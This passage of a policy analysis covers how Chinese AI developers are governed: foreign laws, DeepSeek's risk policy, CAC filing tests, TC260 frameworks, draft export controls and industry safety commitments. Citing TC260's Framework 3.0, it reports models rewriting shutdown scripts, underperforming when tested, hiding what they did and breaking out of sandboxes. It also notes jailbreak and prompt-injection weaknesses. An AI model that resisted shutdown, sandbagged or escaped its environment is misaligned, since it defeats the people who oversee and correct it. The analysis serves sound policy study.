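None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. SB 53 defines a developer by what it has trained, without reference to location. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, which would include a Chinese chatbot that New Yorkers can use. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. It relaxes some rules for free and open models, unless they pose systemic risk.

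The compute thresholds have probably kept out more Chinese models than geography has. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (roughly, each word fragment) times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

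6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. So even if all three laws had been in force when V3 was released, none would have required a framework for it based on compute alone.

Newer models are larger. If DeepSeek doubled both numbers, the total would rise fourfold to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's. A Chinese developer that trains efficiently could therefore build a very strong model that requires a risk assessment under EU law but no framework under California law.

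Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu far exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, so the remaining question is whether any of their models has passed 10²⁶ operations, which outsiders can rarely tell. The start-ups may not earn enough to meet the revenue threshold. It is also hard for a state to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. The European Commission has a stronger tool because it can restrict a model or order it off the EU market, although this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

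The Commission's list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had still taken no public position on the Code by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Did European rules prompt DeepSeek's policy?

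DeepSeek's four risk areas nearly match the four that the Code requires every signatory to assess, but they also resemble a Chinese list. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a risk management framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The site wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, so its details deserve some caution. The table compares both lists with the areas that researchers tested in 2025 using an earlier version of the framework.

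| EU Code of Practice | DeepSeek's policy | Tests based on the Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical and biological risks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Loss of control | Loss of control, including self-replication and self-improvement | Deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion |

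The list alone doesn't show where DeepSeek got its ideas. Its four headings suggest a European source, but the omission of radiological and nuclear weapons suggests one from Shanghai.

DeepSeek's vocabulary looks more European. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the Act ties it to "high-impact capabilities", much as DeepSeek ties it to high-impact dual-use abilities. American companies more often write of catastrophic or severe risk. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a further parallel. DeepSeek holds that risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on its tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which people deploy it. A model that can deceive but isn't inclined to is therefore a different case from one that is. The Code makes the same distinctions in its list of the sources of systemic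 risk. It also requires a safety margin, which is DeepSeek's condition for releasing the weights of its strongest models. The word "summary" in DeepSeek's title also fits a system in which the regulator receives the full text and the public receives a shorter one.

All this makes it likely that someone at DeepSeek had read the Code, or something based on it, but it doesn't show that European law was the reason for the policy. METR's free example framework draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, so a company could pick up the European terms there without considering European fines. No press account of the policy names a foreign law as a motive. Actualno calls the policy a direct result of a change of attitude in China, where scientists and regulators had begun to discuss loss of control and a standards committee had issued a stronger warning in September 2026. 刘 places the policy among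 similar steps by other companies, including OpenAI's pause in some internal training and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January.

European rules are therefore a plausible motive, but this is only an inference. The timing fits, since the AI Office gained the power to impose fines four months before DeepSeek published. The inference would be much stronger if DeepSeek signed the Code, named a legal representative in the EU or confirmed that it had sent the full policy to the AI Office.

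Mistral's case suggests that European law alone does not lead developers to publish frameworks. The law applies to Mistral, which is based in Paris, and the company also signed the Code. But the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers also said that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk, so the company seems to have lacked the concern that led the first American developers to publish.

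Mistral may still have been complying. The AI Office could not yet impose fines in June, and Mistral could have given it a framework privately. But if a French signatory could go that long without publishing anything, the same law is unlikely to be the only reason a Chinese company outside the Code did publish. European law might explain why DeepSeek wrote a policy, but it explains less well why DeepSeek put a summary on its website when it could have sent the document only to the AI Office.

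## Does Chinese regulation take the place of a published framework?

Chinese regulation only partly takes the place of a published framework. The law requires developers to test a chatbot and report the results to the state before releasing it to the public. But the tests mostly concern what the chatbot says and barely cover the abilities that safety frameworks address. The public also sees very little of the results.

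There is still a case that regulation is enough. US companies wrote their first frameworks when no law governed how they handled dangerous models. Chinese chatbot developers have been subject to binding rules since August 2023 and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, whereas a US company could rewrite its framework at any time, as Anthropic did when it weakened its commitment to pause. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* calls this a fundamental difference between the two countries, because the Chinese government imposes many safeguards itself rather than relying on companies' promises.

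The government might even find a company's own policy unwelcome. Biological weapons and attacks on power grids are matters of national security, and a developer that announces how much of this risk it finds acceptable is arguably making a decision that belongs to the state. If the regulator later set a stricter limit, the company would already have publicly accepted a looser one. The company would be safer doing what the rules require and publishing nothing more.

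*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this attitude at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the report, leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and they already find the government rules they follow burdensome. This account is based on conversations with unnamed people at one conference, so it is better evidence of a general mood than of what any particular lab does.

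Seeing safety as compliance could explain why these developers have not published frameworks, even if Chinese regulation were a poor substitute for them. A developer with this attitude will write a framework when a rule requires one, and no Chinese rule did. Whether the rules also take the place of a framework depends on what they require developers to test.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

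A company that wants to build a chatbot for the Chinese public has its first duty before the model exists. In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued final rules on the ethics review of AI. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, companies must set up an ethics committee to review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A company may hire an outside service centre to do the reviewing, but the same centre cannot do both reviews.

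Once the chatbot works, the start-up has to assess its security and file the results. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require this of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that includes any general chatbot. The start-up can do the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords.

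The tests follow a technical standard by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The February 2024 version, which a similar national standard replaced in November 2025, lists 31 risks:

| Type of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or occupation |
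| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialized services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine |

The start-up needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It draws a sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions, so the start-up cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive.

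The CAC has tested Chinese models itself by asking them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025).

The start-up also files a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, under rules that China first wrote for recommendation systems and deepfakes. It must explain to users in general terms how the system works. DeepSeek's published account of its models fits this duty well, though it does not name the rule behind it, and gives an idea of how much users learn from such explanations. DeepSeek describes the stages of training and how it filters out hate speech, pornography and violence. It mentions internal risk management, safety assessments and red-teaming, but gives no results.

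After launch, the start-up must put a visible label on the chatbot's output and a hidden one in the file's metadata, as providers have had to do since September 2025. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the start-up must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Other rules, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China describes a guideline published by TC260 for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents.

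The start-up therefore produces a good deal of paperwork, of which the public sees very little:

| Duty | Who receives the result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | The company's committee, and experts for certain high-risk projects | Little or nothing |
| Security assessment and filing | The CAC's provincial and national offices | The service's name in a list of approvals |
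| Algorithm filing | The CAC | A short registry entry and a general explanation |
| Content labels | Users, online platforms and regulators | The labels |
| Incident reports | The CAC and other authorities | What the authorities choose to announce |

Private reporting is not necessarily a weakness, since Europe's system also relies on it in part and a regulator with legal powers can do more about a bad report than a reader can. But if the company and the regulator both keep the report private, outsiders can't check either of them. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the consultancy Trivium suggests, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI security incident and not share what had happened. This is only a prediction, but other countries would need that information if the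 model involved could be downloaded.

### What the tests leave out

None of the 31 risks is about whether a model can break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. The closest is probably the promotion of terrorism, which concerns what a chatbot encourages people to do, not how much it could help them do it. The 2024 standard includes advice to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But the advice comes with no test or pass mark, so the start-up could file its chatbot without measuring any of these abilities.

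The method would not suit such dangers anyway. A pass rate of 90% makes some sense for offensive remarks, because a chatbot that gives 100 poor answers out of 1,000 does limited harm with each one. But if one of those answers contained working instructions for a biological weapon, it could do catastrophic harm even if the other 999 were harmless. The Chinese assessment also mostly checks how the finished chatbot responds to questions, not how much the model could help a determined attacker.

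The model DeepSeek-R1-Safe shows how much these two ideas of safety can differ. Huawei and Zhejiang University built it from DeepSeek's R1 model, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Jackson reports that it blocked nearly all harmful content in 14 common categories, including politically sensitive material, but resisted only a little over 40% of attempts to trick it with role-play or coded requests. It could count as safe under Chinese content rules and still give a persistent attacker a good chance of getting harmful content from it.

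Mint mentions a more serious case, in which Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. A test for political content is unlikely to find this kind of failure. However, the case does not show that a Chinese regulator had tested those models and missed the problem. Researchers also trick US models into giving dangerous answers, including models from companies with detailed frameworks.

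*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control over politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns. Newer rules also protect consumers. Since July 2026, for instance, companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. People in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that regulators in practice still defined safety as security and control of information, and that the misuse of AI for weapons got comparatively little attention.

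These rules are useful because they cover discrimination and invasion of privacy, real harms that most US safety frameworks leave to other policies. Cohere's framework, which METR counts among its twelve, also covers harms such as discrimination. A thorough filing by a Chinese developer might therefore not be far behind the weakest Western framework in subject matter, and the main difference would be that Cohere published its document.

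### Open weights and internal use

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, which makes a large difference to a company that publishes model weights.

Suppose the Shanghai start-up finishes its model in March and its engineers start using it to write code. In June it uploads the weights to an American website, and in July it opens the chatbot to the Chinese public. The security assessment has to be complete by July. By then the company has used the model internally for three months, and anyone abroad has been able to download it for several weeks. If the start-up never opens a chatbot in China, the 2023 measures may not require an assessment.

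The rules reach open-weight models indirectly. Another Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the start-up's weights has to assess its own service, and under the 2024 standard, such companies were to choose a foundation model that had already been filed. Developers who want Chinese customers therefore have a reason to file. The rules don't cover a hospital in Brazil or a criminal in Russia that downloads the same weights.

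Ethics review is the exception, because it covers research and development as well as finished products. In principle, an ethics committee could examine a model's hacking ability before training begins, or stop engineers from using the model. The review's value depends on what the committee looks for, which was still unsettled in spring 2026. AI Safety in China notes that two state-affiliated institutes planned supporting standards on risk assessment, committees and the skills reviewers need.

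This gap matters because open weights and internal use are both important to frontier safety. DeepSeek's policy covers the release of weights, which the filing system largely does not cover.

### The Governance Frameworks

Chinese officials and their advisers have written about the more severe dangers, but mainly in non-binding guidance. The most important example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes under the CAC's direction. It lists risks and countermeasures for the whole country, from hallucinations to foreign restrictions on chips, unlike a developer's safety framework, which sets out that company's own policy.

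Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it, among them the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. One countermeasure is to keep such sensitive data out of the training material. Another is a circuit breaker for AI systems that escape human control, so that people can shut them down in an extreme situation. Sheehan and Singer also call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, such as criminals training malicious models from them. It offered little against that risk beyond stronger assessment of how a model's flaws spread to others built on it.

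Version 2.0 listed much the same dangers as Western frameworks. Alibaba and Huawei were among its many contributors, so at least those two companies knew about these risks. This weakens the idea that Chinese developers publish no frameworks because Chinese policymakers have a completely different notion of safety.

The version of September 2026 goes further on loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a warning that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this process may escape human prediction and control. It then describes models that acquire system permissions without authorization, deceive the people who test them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Its examples come from industry reports:

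- Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script so that they could continue a task.
- Some recognized that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last example closely resembles the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer system. Its document, written under the guidance of China's internet regulator, covers the same concerns as a Western safety framework.

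Version 2.0 already included a risk-grading scheme for regulators in each sector to adapt. Version 3.0 keeps an appendix on grading and has a longer one on managing the risks of AI agents. The grading principle is to rate each risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and then to match the countermeasures to the grade. The level of intelligence is the nearest equivalent to a capability threshold. The other two criteria depend on the system's use, so a model that could break into a bank might get a low mark on them while a small school runs it as a homework helper, and a high one after a power company adopts it. A safety framework would usually apply the same threshold in both cases, because the model is equally able to attack the bank.

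Version 3.0 also contains an argument for publication, perhaps unintentionally. TC260 criticizes closed models because the developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, the rules are opaque and outsiders struggle to check them. A published safety framework would not resolve this criticism, but it would at least let outsiders see the rules. TC260 criticizes open models for different reasons, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot update every copy.

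Two experts in the report from Shanghai disagree about how much all this changes in practice. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying more attention to it, and thought proposals built around it were unlikely to make much progress. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since 2025, with safety institutes, universities and standards bodies forming a network that could test frontier models. Both can be right, since a country can have a growing community of safety experts whose work has not yet changed what its companies do. For example, Graylin and colleagues consider Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, but they found little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval.

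Official priorities may also be changing. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, according to the same publication, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and to AI's role in biological risks. A warning from the regulator carries more weight with companies than a think tank's report, but it does not require them to run tests.

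### From guidance to binding rules

Guidance of this kind can become binding fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn version 2.0 into technical standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. But a general AI law does not look close. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through the annual framework. Legal scholars have drafted three model AI laws, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that such a law would be premature or too rigid.

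New binding requirements are most likely to cover AI agents. In the spring of 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, describing eleven threats and proposing eight standards. In May, its AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with more than 350 participants, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Most Chinese standards are recommendations, but one of the planned agent standards would be compulsory.

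The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) orders work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic safety requirements for agent applications. Drafters still have to write the standards, collect comments and put them through technical review. The agent standard's title refers to applications, so it may govern finished products more than the models underneath them. TC260's report on agents dealt mainly with everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools, but it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

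Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce a tiered system for open-weight models, presumably with stricter conditions for more dangerous ones. DeepSeek's three tiers would fit easily into such a system, but there are no tiered rules for companies to comply with yet.

### The draft export controls

The draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to attaching legal consequences to dangerous abilities. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. A ministry spokesperson named safety as a motive. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure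 and keep AI under human control.

Safety is unlikely to be the only motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) divides the draft into controls that protect intellectual property and controls that protect state security, and puts those on frontier models mainly in the first group. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

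- training with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California's law
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten for overall performance, usage, safety or another measure

The number of parameters would probably catch more Chinese models than the amount of computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October 2026, a fifth of the threshold, while four Chinese models already had more than two trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek's V3, a model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need:

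6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Such a model would need a licence because of its size, although its training used less than a tenth of the computing power specified in the first condition.

All three conditions measure how big or successful a model is, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The outright bans are more specific. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from sandboxes and self-replicating. The last two are standard examples of loss of control. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Akin, describes the ban on malicious-code technology more narrowly, as covering tools that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

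If the ban takes effect in this form, it may push developers to run the tests that Western frameworks prescribe, because a company would have to measure how often its model escapes a sandbox to know whether that rate is above the limit. But the published accounts describe no requirement to make the result public. The controls would also apply only to exports, so a company could still use a model inside China that it could not send abroad.

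The draft's effect on open weights is uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that the draft does not cover AI technology that is already public, for instance through an open-source release. Weights already on the internet would therefore be exempt, but it is less clear what a company must do before uploading new ones. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. Colville asks whether these will amount to a little extra paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source AI.

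The draft is not yet law, so its new bans and licences do not apply. The comment period ended on 15 November 2026, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposals on 3 December. One part, a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies, did take effect on 16 October, so the state may learn about certain transfers. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of what companies must register. It stresses that registration is separate from the proposed licences and does not mean that a technology is already restricted.

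### Frameworks as part of emergency response

At a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, researchers proposed making company frameworks part of Chinese regulation. They argued that the government could require the frameworks through its existing system for emergencies.

The idea builds on what Chinese leaders have already said. In 2025 Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and that year's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law covers prevention, preparation and monitoring as well as disaster response.

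A safety framework would fit into the early stages of this system. Its threat models and safeguards would serve as prevention, its dangerous-capability evaluations as monitoring, and a result above the threshold as the warning. TC260's guideline on AI incidents, by contrast, mainly helps people classify incidents and respond to them after they happen.

The proposal's supporters point out that the government has the necessary power. It already makes companies filter their training data and test their models with thousands of questions covering 31 listed risks, so it could also make them write a framework and test whether their models help with biological weapons. Beijing might benefit, because a catastrophe would harm Chinese people and binding rules at home would make its calls for international cooperation more credible.

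The Chinese state would probably find it easier to require safety frameworks by law than to assess the risks they cover. An official can judge a model's answer to a political question by reading it, but judging whether a model really helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists, careful experiments and access to the model without its safeguards. The state could also demand the frameworks and keep them confidential, as it does with filings. That might reduce the risk of a catastrophe as much as publication would, but foreign governments and researchers would know no more about Chinese safety practice than before.

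The proposal is also evidence that regulation has not replaced company frameworks. Its supporters want China to require frameworks because they think the current rules contain little on the early stages of emergency response to severe AI risks.

### Did the ethics rules lead to DeepSeek's committee?

DeepSeek's policy gives an AI Technology Ethics Committee the power to approve or refuse the release of model weights. The committee's design suggests that the company had Chinese law in mind. China's general rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require a committee to have at least seven members, with a chairperson and vice chairpersons. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and the same positions.

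The timing also supports the inference that the ethics rules explain DeepSeek's committee. The draft of the AI-specific rules had asked organizations to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China reports that the final text of April 2026 dropped this phrase. A company as prominent as DeepSeek would then have found it hard to argue that it did not need a committee. Eight months later, it published a policy built around one. The inference is therefore fairly strong, though DeepSeek is not known to have confirmed it.

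The general rules call for some committee members from outside the organization, but press accounts of DeepSeek's committee mention only the company's own departments and the option of inviting outside experts. DeepSeek may have left the outside members out of its summary, or the committee in its policy may not be the one the law requires.

The rules explain much less about the rest of the policy. They require a company to review the ethics of its projects, but not to sort its models into tiers or set conditions for publishing the weights. The draft export controls were under discussion when DeepSeek published the policy, so they might have encouraged it to show that it handles weights carefully, but this is a guess based only on timing.

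The ethics rules also don't explain why DeepSeek made its policy public. The same rules apply to Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and the other large developers, none of which is known to have published a comparable policy by early December 2026. Some of them may have a committee that reviews dangerous models in private, and the rules would not require them to announce it.

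## Do shared commitments and industry tests take the place of company policies?

Shared commitments and industry tests in China cover part of what a safety framework covers, but they leave out what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of the leading developers have signed joint promises to test their models, a state-backed laboratory has published thresholds for severe risks, and outside testers compare Chinese models with American ones, but none of this obliges a company to hold back a model.

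There is a reasonable case for sharing the work of testing. Judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes specialists whom a start-up may not employ, and a national laboratory can do this once for all developers. An outside tester also has less reason than the developer to judge a model leniently. But a tester can only report a result, and someone who controls the release still has to act on it.

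### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

The AI Industry Alliance is a Chinese industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of its close partners is the same ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Alliance's safety commitments.

Seven of the nine leading developers, all except Moonshot and StepFun, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The list of signatories uses registered company names, so DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and ByteDance's cloud business as Beijing Volcano Engine. The other four are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Z.ai. Only two of the nine, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments, so the Alliance's text is the main safety promise that most Chinese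 developers have made together.

| Commitment | What the companies promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | Name a leader for safety, set up a specialist team, define "safety risk baselines" and take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models | Which dangers the baselines cover, and what happens if a model fails to meet them |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update | Whether the tests cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
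| Data security | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | Whether the model's weights get the same protection |
| Infrastructure security | Run regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents | How strong an attacker the company should be able to resist |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | When, in what form, and whether test results are included |
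| Frontier research | Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Whether the findings affect the company's own releases |

The "safety risk baselines" are the closest thing to capability thresholds, but each company sets its own. A company could choose the content tests that Chinese law already requires and keep its promise without checking whether its model can break into a computer network. The signatories also do not promise to delay a release or stop development if a model fails to meet the baselines.

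On testing, they agree to prioritize a large model's general reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests are useful, since a chatbot that invents a drug dose can hurt a patient. But a model could do well on all of them and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

The Alliance's transparency commitment comes closest to a promise to publish a framework. Companies say they will "proactively disclose" their safety measures, but they may do so through model documentation or service agreements, so a few paragraphs in the terms of service would arguably be enough. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, agreed to publish a specific kind of document by a specific date, so anyone can see that Z.ai missed the deadline. It is much harder to tell when an Alliance signatory has failed to be transparent.

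Singer suspects that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two are similar. The main difference, in his view, is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and on what a company does when a model reaches them, while the Chinese ones have more on data and infrastructure. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, though the Alliance has not confirmed this. He also reports that the Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the companies that did not join probably knew what the commitments involved.

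The Chinese text includes a line on open-source releases that Singer does not find in the Seoul version. The line says only that companies should take "appropriate" measures. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which sets conditions for publishing weights, is the first from a leading signatory to describe in detail what those measures might be.

The ministry's backing gives these promises more weight than a private pledge would have. According to Singer, working groups of the Alliance produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as a preview of regulation. That is a good reason to take them seriously, but also to wait for the regulation before writing a detailed policy that might not fit it.

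### The 2025 restatement

In July 2025 the commitments reappeared, this time under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association had been launched in Paris that February as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main purpose is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab do.

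CnAISDA was also poorly equipped to hold companies to their promises. Its eight founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, with no commercial developer among them. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments and broadens the one on research. Companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent its misuse in high-risk scenarios. A seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of its newsletter, points out that the new text does not define the frontier risks it mentions and drops the earlier references to agents and robots. The framework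 still contains no capability thresholds and no promise to publish a safety framework.

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's part in the commitments. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. But Concordia AI describes that round as five new companies joining the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CAICT counted 22 signatories in January 2026, which matches the original 17 plus those five, so DeepSeek appears to have stayed on the list.

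CnAISDA's text does not list signatories, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had anything to sign again. DeepSeek may have stayed away from the relaunch, but there is no sign that it withdrew its earlier promise. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety commitments.

### Evidence of compliance

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping their commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. It also referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks.

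In this request, a think tank under a Chinese ministry pointed companies to American safety frameworks more than a year and a half before DeepSeek published its own policy. The companies almost certainly knew of such documents, and at least one part of the state did not object to them.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. There were 22 signatories, so this was a higher share than the 12 out of 20 that eventually published a framework under the Seoul commitments, but disclosing practices was a much easier task than publishing a framework. The public website summarised 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found rather generic and of little help in understanding any one company.

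The same CAICT report advises developers to set red lines for their models and to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. It uses Alibaba's compliance requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as its example for red lines, and OpenAI as its example for frontier risk. CAICT had been collecting practices from Chinese companies for almost a year by then, so it would probably have used a Chinese example for frontier risk if it had a good one.

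DeepSeek's V3.2 shows how hard it is to prove that a signatory has broken a commitment. DeepSeek released the model a year after promising to red-team its models before release, and Transformer criticised the system card for not mentioning safety evaluations. Unpublished tests would satisfy the commitment on testing, although they would be hard to reconcile with the commitment on transparency.

Only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31, had published safety test results, according to an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno. The count covers several years and includes models from before the commitments, so it does not measure compliance directly, but it suggests that the commitments had not made publication normal.

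The Alliance has moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Thirteen companies signed a further set of commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At about the same time, an agent called OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China, and government agencies began to warn, among other things, that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak a user's data. The Alliance responded by collecting good practice from cloud providers and testing their security. An industry body can organise this kind of quick, practical response better than any single company, but the response did not settle when a developer should withhold a dangerous agent.

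### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI supplied much of what the commitments lack. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, is a guideline for any company that develops general-purpose models. It covers the process from identifying risks to governance and sets thresholds in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

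Each area has two lines. The red line marks a level of risk that the framework treats as intolerable, and the yellow line gives an early warning before a model gets there. Together they divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen the safeguards and control how people can use it |
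| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

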